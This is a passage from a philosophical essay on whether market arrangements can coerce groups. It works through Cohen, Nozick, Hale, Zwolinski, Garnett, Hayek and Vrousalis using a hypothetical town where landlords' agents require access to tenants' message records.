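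That is worse than staying, but if it isn't particularly bad, the prisoner has an acceptable alternative by Cohen's test and isn't forced to stay. But almost nobody gets out permanently, so Ehring concludes that in an important sense the prisoner is forced to remain a prisoner. The same goes for a worker who opens a shop, loses it and has to look for a job again.

We can accommodate the example by saying more precisely what the prisoner is free to do. He is free to leave for six months and has a small chance of leaving for good. In the rental town, we would need to know how long the open leases last. If the one open landlord let its flats for only six months at a time, no household could rely on avoiding the condition for longer than that, and a count of 20 exits would be misleading.

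Ehring also argues that freedom and force are matters of degree, so there is no definite answer to whether workers are forced to sell their labour. On this view, individual workers just have less freedom than Cohen suggests. This is plausible as a description, and in the table above the value of holding out also falls steadily as more households apply. But a court would still have to set a threshold for force, as it would for acceptable alternatives.

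### Capitalists, caves and cooperatives

Hillel Steiner and Jan Narveson objected that capitalists are in the same position as workers, because they can't all become workers, just as workers can't all become employers. Cohen replied that the working class has far more room for former capitalists than the capitalist class has for former workers, and that most workers would gladly swap places while most capitalists would not. He added that a capitalist who wants to stop being one can give his money away, even if no job is waiting for him. This last reply is especially good because it doesn't depend on how many places there are for capitalists to move into. A landlord can likewise stop being a landlord by selling his flats, but a tenant has no similar way out because he still needs a home.

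Cohen thinks people can be forced to stay even when nobody limited the exits on purpose. If the room were a cave, with a hole that one miner could climb through before it collapsed, there would be no jailer to blame, but he thinks the miners would obviously still be forced to stay. Someone who insists that only people can force people might say that the workers are merely unable to leave. Cohen replies that the miner who gets out closes the exit for the rest, and that in an economy people uphold the property rules that keep exits scarce. He adds that even if the workers were only unable to leave, that would still be regrettable.

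Workers might also leave in large numbers by forming cooperatives. Cohen doubted that many could, because cooperatives need outside money and few investors will take the risk. Cooperatives are still a useful example of an exit that people can only use together. If 200 households in the town jointly bought 200 of the flats with the condition and removed it, the exit ratio would rise from 0.02 to 0.22. Search agents might make this easier by finding 200 interested households in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to lend them the money.

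### Counting only individual freedom

In *Does collective unfreedom matter?*, Andreas Schmidt (2020) agrees that something is wrong in the locked room, but thinks we can explain it without a special kind of unfreedom for groups. He compares Cohen's room with one where all ten prisoners can walk out one after another. Nobody leaves either room. On the usual liberal view, a person is free to do something if other people don't prevent her, though some liberals add that she must also be able to do it. Each prisoner is then free to leave in both cases. If a group's freedom is just the sum of its members' freedom, the two groups are about equally free, which seems wrong.

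Schmidt wants to keep the sum but change the account of individual freedom. He thinks freedom is valuable because it lets individual people pursue and change their own plans. He also takes seriously Isaiah Berlin's warning that talk of collective freedom can excuse restricting individuals.

Schmidt's account of individual freedom draws on republicanism, which holds that being dominated makes a person less free. On Philip Pettit's influential version, this is true even if nobody ever uses their power over her. In Cohen's room, any prisoner can walk out and lock in the other nine for good, and they can't undo it or punish her. A prisoner can protect herself only by leaving first and locking in everyone else. Schmidt compares her to Maria, whom Joe keeps humiliating in public and who could stop him only by shooting him. Maria hardly controls what Joe does, and she doesn't consent to it by not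 shooting him. So the prisoners dominate one another, and each has less individual freedom than she would if everyone could leave.

Another way to keep the sum is to say that people are free to do something only if they could all do it together. Schmidt objects that this would make every subscriber in Gray's telephone example unfree to make a call, since they could not all call at once. His own account avoids the problem because a single subscriber has almost no power over anyone else's calls, and a crowd large enough to block them is unlikely to organise.

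Matthew Kramer explains the unfreedom in Cohen's room without appealing to domination. He measures freedom partly by which actions a person can combine. A gunman who demands your money or your life leaves you free to keep your money, but not to keep both your money and your life. Someone who moves from the room with free passage to Cohen's room loses the freedom to leave without trapping the others and gains the freedom to leave while trapping them. The freedom she loses is more valuable, so she is less free overall.

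Schmidt objects that this covers what a prisoner can do to the others but leaves out what they can do to her. In his example, she is innocent and the other nine are convicted criminals. If someone leaves, the criminals left behind will serve the sentences they deserve, but she would be locked up for life. She has to wait two hours before she may leave. She would do no wrong by trapping the others, so Kramer has no reason to value her freedom to leave any less. But for those two hours, whether she is locked up for life depends on what the other nine decide. The objection seems right, although the wait also restricts her, so the fair comparison is with a room that has the same wait but a door that stays open after someone leaves.

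Ian Carter and Kramer reject the republican move. Carter argues that the liberal definition already implies the judgements about unfreedom that republicans use to motivate their own definition. On his measure, a person's freedom depends partly on how likely she is to have various options. A worker is typically less likely to become a capitalist than a capitalist is to remain one, and he has to give up more to do it, so he is less free. As Schmidt notes, probabilities don't help with the two rooms, because we have assumed that nobody leaves. But they help with the rental town, where a household's chance of an open flat falls from 100 per cent to 2 per cent once all the agents are applying. Carter could count that as a loss of individual freedom without mentioning groups or domination.

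Domination between tenants explains the town less well than domination between prisoners explains the room. One prisoner can lock in nine others, but a household that takes one of the 20 open flats leaves 19. It would take 20 households to close every exit, and like the telephone subscribers, they aren't organised. Pettit also wouldn't say you are dominated just because your freedom depends on what several other people want for unrelated reasons, and these households only want somewhere to live. Schmidt doubts that this distinction tracks domination perfectly, but he agrees that his explanation of the room doesn't transfer to the working class, since capitalists seem to dominate workers more than workers dominate each other.

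He therefore looks at those who control whether workers can rise, such as admissions officers, scholarship funds and employers. If nothing makes them choose on merit, a worker who tries to rise depends on their goodwill. The landlord with the open flats has a similar power, because it can choose among 1,000 applicants more or less as it likes. It is harder to say whether the other 49 landlords hold any power together without coordinating, and that question is part of the search for a coercer.

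### Which group to count

Schmidt has another argument for counting only individuals, which is a problem for the exit ratio. Everyone belongs to countless groups, such as a social class or the set of people who share her surname. If groups can be unfree in their own right, we need a criterion for which ones count, and he finds it hard to see where one would come from. Frank Hindriks would count only groups that can make decisions, such as companies. That would exclude the ten prisoners, but Cohen claims only that they can't all leave, which doesn't depend on their being able to decide as a group.

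The choice of group can change the exit ratio a great deal. For the 1,000 households that must rent, it is 0.02. If only 100 of them object to the condition and we count just those, it is 0.2. If we add 4,000 households that own their homes and never face the condition, 4,020 out of 5,000 can avoid it, and the ratio rises to about 0.8, which a landlord defending the condition would probably prefer to cite.

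This is a serious problem for anyone trying to measure how free a whole society is. It is easier to deal with when drafting a rule about leases, because the lease condition determines the relevant group, which is everyone who will have to accept it unless they find an exit. The group excludes homeowners but includes tenants who don't currently object, partly because they may change their minds. If we left those tenants out, the exit ratio would also improve whenever tenants got used to having their messages read.

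## Deciding whether lawful choices can add up to coercion

A landlord in the rental town could accept that only 20 of the 1,000 households can avoid the condition and still deny that anybody coerced the households. He could say that each of the 49 agents had a right to set its own terms, and that 49 rightful acts don't become a wrong just because they happen in the same town. Robert Nozick gave the best-known version of this argument in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974).

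### Nozick's chain of marriages

Nozick imagines 26 women and 26 men who all want to marry. The men all rank the women in the same order, from A to Z, and the women all rank the men from A′ to Z′. A and A′ are each other's first choice, so they marry. B would have preferred A′, and B′ would have preferred A, but A and A′ are already married, so B and B′ marry each other. This continues until only Z and Z′ are left. Each would prefer any of the other 25 but thinks staying single would be much worse, so they marry too. Nozick holds that they do so voluntarily, because everyone who took an option away from them had a right to act as they did.

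He then applies the same reasoning to a worker, also called Z, who must work or starve. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. If only facts of nature limit someone's options, her choice is still voluntary. A person who walks because she can't fly walks voluntarily.
2. If other people's actions limit her options, her choice is voluntary as long as those people acted voluntarily and within their rights.
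3. A, at the top of the order, acted voluntarily and within her rights. So B's choice is voluntary, and therefore C's, and so on down to Z.

If step 2 is true, it doesn't matter whether the chain has 26 people or 26 million. The household in the rental town would then be signing voluntarily, because landlords removed each of its lost options through rightful choices.

The argument therefore depends on step 2, and the marriage example makes that step look more plausible than it is. Many people find staying single acceptable, so by Cohen's test of alternatives Z may not be forced to marry at all. If unmarried people starved, it would be much less obvious that Z married voluntarily, even though everyone would have the same right to turn her down. The right to refuse to marry someone is also unusually important. Endörfer (2021), in *Should market harms be an exception to the Harm Principle?*,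 points out that forcing someone to marry would severely limit her autonomy, whereas it isn't clear that limiting what a firm may buy and sell does anything comparable. So even if A′ may reject Z for any reason, it doesn't follow that a landlord may ask for anything it likes.

### The justly imprisoned criminal

Cohen replied that Nozick's account has an absurd consequence: when a court rightly sends a criminal to prison, he isn't forced to be there, because nobody has violated his rights. But he is forced to be there, since he can't leave, even though he has no complaint against a court that acted rightly.

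A defender of Nozick could object that Nozick was writing about voluntary choices, and a prisoner doesn't choose to be in his cell. We can answer this by adding a choice to the example. Suppose a court offers a man the army instead of ten years in prison, and he joins. It would be odd to say that he joined voluntarily if he was guilty and involuntarily if he was innocent, when either way he faced the same options and joined for the same reason.

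The rental town has the same problem. A second town could have identical flats, leases and tenants, but with 49 landlords who inherited their flats from people who stole them with forged deeds. The rightful owners live abroad and have nothing to do with the tenants. On Nozick's account, tenants in the first town sign voluntarily, but those in the second may not, because their landlords had no right to let the flats. A tenant would have to check the land registry to find out whether she had been forced. That can't be right if being forced depends on her alternatives, which are the same in both towns.

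Nozick's argument still supports the narrower claim that if every landlord acted within its rights, then no landlord wronged the tenant, though she may still have been forced. Garnett (2018), in *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad*, distinguishes three things a libertarian might mean by saying that people act voluntarily under capitalism: that they live freely chosen lives, that they have only themselves to blame if things go badly, or that nobody else has wronged them. Garnett thinks that libertarians mainly need the third claim.

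### How people use the word "forced"

Nozick and Cohen both describe an everyday word, so how people ordinarily use it matters. *Moral Judgments and Intuitions About Freedom* (Phillips and Knobe, 2009) reports three small experiments with visitors to a shopping mall in Durham, North Carolina.

In the first experiment, a captain caught in a storm can save his ship only by making it lighter. Some participants read that he throws his wife's expensive cargo overboard, and the others read that he throws his wife overboard. In the other two experiments, a chief of surgery orders a doctor to prescribe a drug, and hospital rules require doctors to obey. In one version the doctor dislikes the patient and knows that the drug will bring an immediate recovery, while in the other the doctor likes the patient and knows that the drug will be fatal. Participants rated a statement about the story from 1 (disagree)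 to 7 (agree).

| Statement | People | Average if the act was harmless or good | Average if the act was bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| The captain was forced to throw it (or her) overboard | 52 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| The doctor was forced to prescribe the drug | 56 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| The doctor did not really have the option of not prescribing it | 60 | 5.5 | 2.9 |

The storm and the hospital rules were the same in both versions of each story, so moral judgement seems to have affected what people saw as forced. *Unifying morality's influence on non-moral judgments* links this to similar findings about whether someone caused an outcome or acted intentionally, and explains them all by which alternatives people see as relevant. When an act is terrible enough, not doing it looks like a real option, even if the captain would die as a result.

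In later experiments where one person made another do something immoral, participants judged that the first had forced the second, but also that the second had not been forced. This contradiction appeared only with human agents who acted intentionally, so we shouldn't assume that people would judge pressure from software in the same way.

These results suggest that "forced" is partly a moral word in ordinary use, as Nozick holds, but they don't clearly support his account. Participants responded to the morality of what the captain or doctor did, whereas Nozick's account depends on whether other people had a right to limit the options. Nozick would also say that the captain threw the cargo overboard voluntarily, because only nature limited his options. Participants leaned slightly the other way, averaging 4.6 on a scale with a midpoint of 4.

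The samples were small and came from one mall, but the results suggest a risk for the tenant. If jurors think she was wrong to expose a friend's illness by handing over her messages, they may be less willing to believe that she was forced to, even though her alternatives would have been the same if the messages had contained nothing private. It would be safer to ask jurors what else she could have done before asking whether she was forced.

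### Two factories on an island

In *Coercive Wage Offers*, Zimmerman rejects Nozick's moralised definition of coercion, partly because it would make the word useless in the dispute about wages. Both sides think that coercion would count against capitalism. But under Nozick's definition, we would first have to settle whether capitalists act within their rights, and by then nobody would still care whether their wage offers were coercive.

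He agrees that most wage proposals are offers, since workers are glad to get them, but argues that an offer can still coerce. For him, a wage offer is coercive if and only if:

1. there is a feasible alternative situation that the worker would strongly prefer to the one she was in when the offer came, and
2. the people making the offer prevent her from being in it.

Suppose A kidnaps Q and leaves him on the beach of an island where A owns a factory with terrible jobs. Q needs work to avoid starving, and the next day A offers him one of these jobs. B, who owns the only other factory on the island and had nothing to do with the kidnapping, makes him the same offer. Q has the same reason to accept either. If the pay is unfairly low, both employers exploit him, but Zimmerman thinks only A coerces him, because only A keeps him from the better jobs on the mainland. Similarly, someone who quietly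 buys up all the penicillin and charges a sick customer an outrageous price coerces her. If he instead happened to own the last penicillin after an accident destroyed the rest, charging her that price would exploit her but not coerce her.

These conditions don't mention rights, which leads to a difficulty Zimmerman discusses in a footnote. Q steals one of P's many cars and comes to depend on it for his living. Years later P finds the car, takes it back, and offers it to Q if he will do a moderately disagreeable job. P has removed Q from a situation Q strongly prefers, so the offer seems to meet the conditions, but P was only recovering his own property. Zimmerman isn't sure whether this is coercion, and he thinks we may have to give up a few intuitions if the theory is otherwise good.

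### When many people make the same offer

The rental town easily meets the feasibility condition, since the household would strongly prefer a town where no landlord asks for records and lived in one a year ago. It is much harder to say who prevents the household from living in one now.

If one landlord dropped their condition, the household's chance of an open flat when everyone applies would rise from 2 to 4 per cent, so it would be hardly better off. If no landlord set such a condition, all 1,000 flats would be open. Zimmerman describes the same contrast in wages. In a perfectly competitive labour market, removing one employer's offer leaves the worker with the same choice, because every other employer pays the same. The offer can count as coercive only when compared with a situation in which the whole practice of offering the market wage is absent.

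When judging threats of punishment, Nozick preferred to imagine the world without the single act of punishment rather than without any punishment, because nobody knows what a world with no punishment would be like. Zimmerman replies that this is a problem only when we don't know what the alternative would be like. In the rental town we do know, because we can look at last year's leases.

But a group of people can make a difference together without preventing anything. Zimmerman describes how employers as a class might prevent workers from having something better, and most of his examples involve some coordination, such as breaking unions or lobbying for laws that weaken them. He admits it isn't clear how much coordination is necessary. If the 49 landlords had persuaded the council to cancel 200 new flats, they would clearly have prevented something. As things are, each has only declined to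 let its flats on other terms.

Zimmerman leaves a similar case undecided. When the owner of a steel plant in Youngstown, Ohio, decided to close it, workers and local supporters tried to buy it. A study found the plant viable, but nobody would lend them the money. If refusing to lend counts as preventing the workers from having an alternative, then the wage offers left to them may be coercive. If it counts only as not helping them, the offers are at most exploitative.

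### Hale on property

A landlord who refuses to let a flat may be doing more than declining to help. Suppose a household moved into an empty flat and paid the usual rent, but wouldn't hand over its records. The landlord would call the police, who would remove the household by force.

Robert Hale, a law professor at Columbia, argued in his 1923 article "Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State" that a market economy is full of coercion, even if nobody in it commits fraud or theft. He reasoned that owning something means having a state-enforced right to keep others from using it, so an owner can make people accept conditions in return for access.

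Workers can also coerce by withholding their labour, and tenants by withholding their rent. For Hale, a law that transfers control of a factory from its owner to public officials changes who exercises coercion, without adding or removing any. He also insisted that calling an act coercive doesn't condemn it.

If Hale is right, the fact that the landlords acted within their rights doesn't settle whether they coerce anyone, because enforcing those rights is part of the coercion. A landlord also can't object that banning the lease condition would bring coercion into a free market, since the police already enforce the lease.

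The economist Daniel Klein defends nearly the opposite view in *Economics and the Distinction between Voluntary and Coercive Action* (2007), an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound. For Klein, someone coerces you by using or threatening physical aggression against your property, which includes your body. By this definition, a state coerces a landlord when it penalises him for the terms of his leases, but the landlord doesn't coerce people by keeping them out of his own flat.

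Klein asked economists whether a similar law, the minimum wage, is coercive. He sent a questionnaire to the 659 who had signed a 2006 statement in favour of raising it, and 95 replied, about 14 per cent. More than half said that the law isn't coercive in any significant sense, and very few simply accepted that it is. We can learn little from this about economists in general, because everyone he asked supported a higher minimum wage and most of them didn't answer. Klein expects that most opponents of the law would call it coercive, but he didn't ask them. Still, his respondents presumably knew that the state penalises employers who pay too little, so their disagreement was about whether to call that coercion.

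Klein thinks that coercion is sometimes justified and that we should prefer the less coercive policy "ninety-something percent of the time". In his reply, *Coercion as a Political Concept* (2007), the philosopher Liam Murphy doubts that the word "coercion" is so important to the case for markets, which usually rests on natural rights or on good consequences. He argues that economists have no special expertise about rights. But he grants that the argument from consequences needs some idea of free exchange, because we can't assume that a trade benefits both sides if one was coerced.

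### Zwolinski's kidney objection

Matt Zwolinski argues in *Are Markets Coercive?* (2026) that both Hale and the libertarians are mistaken. He objects that Hale's reasoning also applies to our bodies. Your right to your body is a right to keep others from using it, and the state enforces this right too. On Hale's view, you coerce a dying patient if you refuse to donate a kidney to her, because you leave her with fewer options. Refusing to have sex with someone would be coercive for the same reason.

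Defending Hale by distinguishing natural powers from legal ones faces three objections. Hale said that the law neither creates nor destroys a worker's power to withhold labour, whereas a landlord's power over an empty flat clearly depends on the law. But he still called withholding labour coercion, and the law protects people's bodies at least as strictly as their flats. Zwolinski adds that exempting natural powers would bring back a judgement about which powers are legitimate, which Hale wanted to keep out of the definition.

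Hale could accept that refusing a kidney is coercion, of a kind that nobody should object to. This fits his view that calling something coercive doesn't condemn it. But then calling the lease condition coercive is no objection to it either. Zwolinski's complaint is mainly about Hale's recent admirers, on the left and on the right, who want to condemn markets for being coercive while also arguing that regulation is no worse because coercion is everywhere. They need some way to tell serious coercion from trivial, and Hale doesn't provide one.

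This seems right to me as a criticism of the admirers. I'm less sure that Hale had to believe, as Zwolinski suggests, that every society contains the same amount of coercion. Comparing the totals would require a way to measure coercion, and it's hard to see what that would be.

### Grading the rental town

Zwolinski's own proposal is to separate two questions. Whether someone restricts another person's options through power that institutions back is a factual question, and he agrees with Hale that property does this. How much it matters is a moral question, and the answer depends on three factors:

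- **Importance.** Losing the chance to earn a living matters more than losing a shortcut across someone's lawn.
- **Alternatives.** A restriction matters more when people have few other acceptable options.
- **Directness.** Physically making someone work is worse than keeping her out of a factory. It also matters whether she ends up under another person's arbitrary control.

A reader of Zwolinski's summary objected that a bandit coerces his victim without any institution behind him. The objection is a good reason to widen the definition, but it doesn't affect the case of the landlords, because they can call the police.

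One of Zwolinski's examples closely resembles the rental town. Some employment contracts require staff to take disputes to private arbitration instead of court. If only a few employers include this clause, people who object can work elsewhere, but if most do, they have few alternatives. So even if each employer acts within its rights, how much one employer's clause restricts people depends on how many others use it.

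Here is how the rental town might come out, along with some variations on it:

| Situation | Importance | Alternatives | Directness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The town as described | High, since a home and private messages are at stake | Very few, with 20 open flats for 1,000 households | Medium, since an agent keeps reading the messages | Serious |
| The next town has 2,000 open flats | High | Many | Medium | Slight |
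| The agents check bank records once, before the lease begins | Medium | Very few | Low | Moderate |
| The agents only insist on payment by direct debit | Low for most people | Very few | Low | Trivial |
| One landlord owns all the flats and can add conditions at will | High | None | High | Very serious |

These grades are judgements, and someone who doesn't mind being read would put the first row lower. The alternatives column counts exits for the whole group, which is how a rule for the town should count them. Zwolinski gives the factors no weights, so we can't use them to decide whether a slightly less intrusive condition with no way out is better than a more intrusive one with a few exits. But they explain why the direct debit rule is harmless even though it is just as hard to avoid.

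Directness is the hardest factor to grade. Zwolinski, following Philip Pettit, thinks that competition protects workers from arbitrary power because they can leave a bad employer for another. A tenant can likewise leave a landlord who never repairs the boiler. But if she moves because her landlord's agent reads her messages, her next landlord's agent will probably read them too, so competition doesn't protect her from a condition that the landlords share.

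### Something wrong and something bad

Even if the restriction is serious, it doesn't follow that a court should cancel the leases. Garnett explains why by distinguishing coercion as a wrong one person does to another from coercion as something bad in the life of the person who suffers it.

Garnett thinks Nozick's side is broadly right about coercion as a wrong, the kind that can void a contract or excuse what the victim did. In one of his examples, a private pharmacist charges a reasonable $50 for medicine that a customer urgently needs. In another, a publicly funded pharmacist who is supposed to give the medicine away demands a $50 bribe. Both customers have little choice but to pay, but only the second can claim the money back on grounds of coercion, because he had a right to free medicine.

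But coercion can be bad for someone even if nobody violates her rights. A man in extreme poverty sells a kidney for $1,000, far below the market price, to a buyer who didn't cause his poverty and doesn't owe him any money. Garnett thinks the buyer coerces him in this sense, because he has to serve the buyer's purposes to survive. In the reverse case, a customs officer threatens to take one of a rich traveller's many ties unless he pays a $100 bribe. Replacing the tie would cost $110, so he pays. The officer has wronged him, but he hasn't lost much freedom, because he could easily have refused.

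Garnett applies this to a worker who will starve unless he takes a dangerous job at very low pay. The employer probably doesn't coerce him in the sense that involves a wrong. Even if the worker has a right to help from the government, this employer may not owe him that help. But the worker's life still goes worse because he has to do what the employer wants. So each side in the old dispute about wages may be right about a different kind of coercion.

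To cancel her lease, a tenant would therefore have to show that her own landlord wronged her, perhaps by establishing a right to rent without giving up her messages. A council could change the rules for the whole town without showing this, on the grounds that a thousand households are worse off.

Zwolinski uses Garnett's distinction too, but they disagree about whether coercion must reduce someone's options. Zwolinski thinks it always does, and that being under another person's arbitrary control is one of the things that make it more serious. Garnett thinks coercion is that kind of subjection, even if the victim ends up with more options. He describes a warden who threatens to release a prisoner terrified of life outside unless she informs on the others. Release would give her far more options, yet the warden is clearly trying to coerce her. Garnett's account is harder to apply to the rental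 town, because it's difficult to say whose will a tenant is subject to when 49 agents have independently asked for the same thing.

### Losses from lawful trade

The council might not need to mention coercion. Many liberals accept some version of John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which gives the state a reason to interfere with conduct that harms others. But they often exempt what Endörfer calls market harms, which are severe losses caused by price changes in a competitive market.

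In his example, Ann lives on what she earns selling apples at a weekly market. A company opens a stall next to hers and sells good pears more cheaply, and she loses her whole income. Most people think the state should leave the company alone. They think differently about a drug company that dumps waste into a river and damages the livers of villagers who drink from it.

Economists call both of these externalities. If w is one person's welfare and y is something that only another person controls, there is an externality whenever

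∂w/∂y ≠ 0,

that is, whenever a change in y makes a difference to w. The usual reason for treating Ann's case differently is efficiency. In a perfectly competitive market, what sellers lose when a price falls is made up for by what buyers gain. Pollution involves real waste, because the company produces more than it would if it had to pay for the damage.

Endörfer argues that efficiency can't justify the exception. Suppose a biased judge gives the drug company a legal right to pollute the river. The right is worth $500 to the company, and a clean river is worth $600 to the villagers. If bargaining costs nothing, the villagers can pay the company $501 to stop, and the result is efficient. Endörfer then imagines Alice, who likes breaking legs and would value breaking Bob's at $50. Bob values his unbroken legs at $60, so he pays her $51 not to break them. If efficiency were all that mattered,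 the state would have no reason to interfere with Alice.

A defender of markets would say that Bob didn't pay voluntarily, so an exception for voluntary trade doesn't cover him. That is a good answer, but it relies on Bob's right to his legs and no longer has much to do with efficiency. Judith Jarvis Thomson defends market harms in terms of rights. If I invent a machine that makes lace cheaply, I may ruin your lacemaking business, but I haven't touched your lace or infringed any of your rights. Endörfer replies that if a system of property rights lets people starve, we should doubt whether the system is just.

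Friedrich Hayek argued instead that people who have joined the market game and profited from it must accept the result when they lose. But Ann didn't agree to her losses just because she could have sold lemons, any more than the villagers agreed to the pollution by not moving away from the river. Endörfer adds that someone without savings can't reasonably be expected to accept a game in which she might lose everything. Hayek's argument is weaker still for tenants, because Ann could perhaps leave the apple trade, but tenants will always need somewhere to live.

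The state could also compensate people who lose out, for example by guaranteeing every household in the town a decent room. Endörfer worries that the taxpayers funding this would include people who had nothing to do with the harm. He would want those who cause severe market harms to pay more than everyone else, though he doesn't claim to have refuted every argument for the exception.

Someone who rejects his conclusion could say that the tenants' loss of privacy is like Ann's loss of income, an unwelcome result of other people's lawful bargains. That is harder to say about the friend whose illness a tenant describes in messages. She isn't looking for a flat, she didn't sign the lease, and her loss isn't offset by someone else's gain through a change in rents. She is much more like the villagers by the river.

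## Looking for a coercer: a coalition, the state, or no one

If a tenant in the rental town says somebody coerced her, people will ask who. She could name her own landlord, all 49 landlords who set the condition, or the state that enforces their leases. She could also accept that nobody coerced her and still have a complaint.

### Hayek's spring

The economist Friedrich Hayek would probably have told her that nobody did. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he describes coercion as making one person's actions serve someone else's will and purposes instead of her own. By that definition, the landlords might seem to coerce the tenants, who hand over the records the landlords want. But a famous painter who charges an enormous fee also gets his sitters to do what he wants, and Hayek thought it absurd to call that coercion. So he added a qualification, which *Hayek's Conception of Freedom*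 quotes, that a person's terms aren't coercive as long as his services aren't crucial to your existence or to preserving what you most value.

The owner of a spring in an oasis fails this test. People settled there expecting to buy water at a reasonable price, the other sources dried up, and they must now do whatever the owner demands. (A critique of Hayek in Mises Daily considers it an error to count even this as coercion.)

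A home is about as crucial as water, but no particular landlord is. Under Hayek's test, 49 landlords who share a condition are therefore not coercing their tenants, but a single landlord who owned all 1,000 flats and set the same condition would be. There is a good reason for this difference: a sole owner could later require the tenants to paint his fence too, and they would have to do it. If one of the 49 tried this, its tenants could go to another landlord.

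This assumes that another landlord has a flat to let. The town has exactly as many flats as households, so the last 20 households to sign may face a single landlord in much the same position as the owner of the spring. By Hayek's own test, that landlord could coerce them, but only because the other landlords filled their flats faster. A hundred spare flats would solve this problem, but they would remove the shared condition only if some landlords would rather fill their flats than read messages.

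In *Freedom and Coercion*, a reply to a critic, Hayek explains that his main concern was a society that reduces "coercion of some by others" as far as possible. He wasn't promising everyone good options. On this view, a shortage that nobody imposes may be very bad for the tenants, but it isn't coercion.

### Anderson on the coercer's power

Scott Anderson also thinks that coercion needs a coercer, but he considers power in general, not just monopoly. In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, he discusses a puzzle about threats. Once a victim has refused, carrying out the threat usually leaves the threatener worse off. If both of them know this, she has no reason to give in and he has no reason to threaten her. Anderson argues that threats often work anyway because coercers tend to be much more powerful than their victims. If a coercer could ruin his victim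 and lose almost nothing by doing so, she would be unwise to bet that he won't.

Anderson treats force and violence as the central examples of such power, but he counts economic power too. He also doesn't think a coercer has to act wrongly. So a landlord who uses no force and acts within his rights may still be a coercer.

It is still hard to show that any one of the 49 landlords has enough power to coerce a household on the morning when letting begins, because a household that one turns away can get the same lease from another. Anderson adds that coercers choose their targets, look for weaknesses and raise their demands when it suits them, which is part of what makes them worse than a natural disaster. The 49 agents do none of this to a household before it signs. After it signs, its landlord's agent may learn from the household's messages that it has debts and nowhere else to go, and could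 use this to set next year's rent. On Anderson's account, the household would then have a better case that its landlord was coercing it than it had against all 49 landlords before signing.

### The people who uphold the arrangement

A tenant could instead accuse everyone who keeps the system going. Cohen's 1983 article on workers points in this direction. In the sense he cares about, the standard use of economic power forces workers to sell their labour. This sense excludes a millionaire whom a blackmailer forces to take a job, since the blackmailer isn't using economic power. It also excludes workers whom a factory owner rounds up with hired gangsters, since that isn't a standard use of economic power. Cohen admits he can't define "standard". As with the scarce exits, he points to the people who uphold the rules, above all through the state.

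In the town, it is standard for landlords to turn away people who won't accept the lease. Asking for message records isn't standard in the first year but may be by the tenth, and it would be odd if tenants could properly say they were forced only once it was. It is also hard to identify the state as the coercer, because its courts would enforce leases without the message-records condition just as readily.

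Vrousalis (2020), in *The Capitalist Cage*, gives the state a more precise role. Suppose a man finds a woman in a pit and demands an extortionate price for helping her out, as he would have demanded from anyone. He dominates her, but not structurally. Now suppose someone else pushes women, and only women, into pits. The man can make the same demand, but it is now part of a sexist structure. Vrousalis calls the person who does the pushing a regulator. He concludes that structural domination always involves a dominator, someone who is dominated, and a regulator that upholds the relation between them. Under capitalism, the capitalist dominates the worker, and the regulator is mainly the state. Norms can also be regulators, and so can capitalists when they support the system.

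Helping to cause domination isn't enough to make someone a regulator. Vrousalis imagines tripping over a wire and accidentally causing the death of the leader of a feminist revolution. The accident helps patriarchy survive, but it expresses clumsiness rather than patriarchy. Similarly, a council that repairs the roads in the rental town helps the landlords without regulating their power. A court that evicts a household for cutting off access to its records does regulate that power. If one company had sold all 49 landlords their agents with the condition switched on by default, it might be a better candidate than the court, because it would have helped to set this particular condition.

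On this account, the structure itself doesn't dominate the tenant. A cathedral's roof can help give the walls their power to support one another without having that power itself. Similarly, the state gives landlords power over their tenants, but the landlords are the ones who dominate. Vrousalis says in a summary for the blog Justice Everywhere that people can hold unjust power without being blameworthy for it, so the landlords may not deserve blame.

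The account may imply more domination than the tenant wants to claim. Vrousalis thinks a worker with a decent employer is dominated too, because she does meaningful work only as long as the employer allows it. The same reasoning would cover the 20 households in open flats, whose landlord could add the condition next year. If so, banning the condition would remove one use of the landlords' power without ending the domination.

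### Ten guards and no plan

Even if each of the 49 landlords dominates its own tenants, the landlords may not be acting together. On a view that Michael Bratman and Margaret Gilbert made influential, joint action requires shared intentions. When one person climbs a ladder and another holds it steady, each intends that they do the job together, and their intentions fit together. The landlords have no such intentions. Vrousalis argues that people can have collective power without shared intentions, and uses two imagined prisons to show how.

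Catallaxy Prison is a hypothetical prison with 990 prisoners and 10 guards, named after Hayek's word for the order that a market produces without anyone planning it. A few prisoners become guards by squeezing through gaps in their cells, but there is never room for many, so the guards stay at around 1 per cent of the population without anybody intending it. All 1,000 people could live without a prison, but the guards would be worse off, so each guard has an interest in keeping it. A guard has reason to enforce discipline for her own sake even if she expects a colleague to slack off. The prisoners are therefore locked in even though the guards never intend to run the prison together.

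Prison Warden is the same except that guards and prisoners elect a warden to improve life for all of them. The election is a joint action, but the prison carries on as before, and nobody has to intend this. Vrousalis thinks that democratic capitalism is like this case, and that elections and welfare programmes help to hide the domination.

The first prison shows that people can hold others captive without a shared intention, but it is less clear what stops each guard from leaving the work to her colleagues. Vrousalis says the exact answer doesn't matter, and suggests that the guards might monitor one another, punish those who defect and reward those who cooperate. But ten people who reliably do this come close to acting together, even if they never meet to plan it.

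The second prison example has a different gap. The prisoners outnumber the guards 99 to 1, so we need to know why they never elect a warden who will open the cells. Vrousalis supposes a lasting consensus between the two groups. A critic could reply that this consensus gives the prisoners some control over the prison, which would make it a less clear case of domination.

The landlords need less cooperation than the guards do. Each sets the condition because it wants the records, and it doesn't lose tenants by asking as long as most of the others ask too, so no one has to monitor anyone else. This makes the town a clearer example of a bad result without joint action, but a weaker example of collective power. We normally think of a power as something its holder can decide whether to use, and landlords who never consult one another can't decide anything as a group.

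### Is everyone always dominated?

A group of agents might dominate others merely because its members could combine. Simpson (2017) argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that if this were enough for domination, nobody would ever be free from it.

In Simpson's example, a slave has three masters, and any two of them together are strong enough to interfere with him. If one master wants to interfere but the other two are benevolent and refuse to join in, the slave clearly depends on the goodwill of those two. If all three are benevolent, he still depends on no two of them changing their minds, and he would still be wise to stay in their favor, so Simpson says they still dominate him. But we all live among people who could attack us if enough of them joined forces. By this reasoning everyone is dominated, including kings and presidents.

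Simpson thinks republicans can't answer that people who merely could combine don't yet have any power, because republicans rely on the people to keep the government in check. No citizen can overthrow a government alone, so the power to do it must belong to citizens who could act together. He compares them to holidaymakers who see a swimmer in trouble and together have the power to rescue him by forming a human chain, even before anyone has linked arms.

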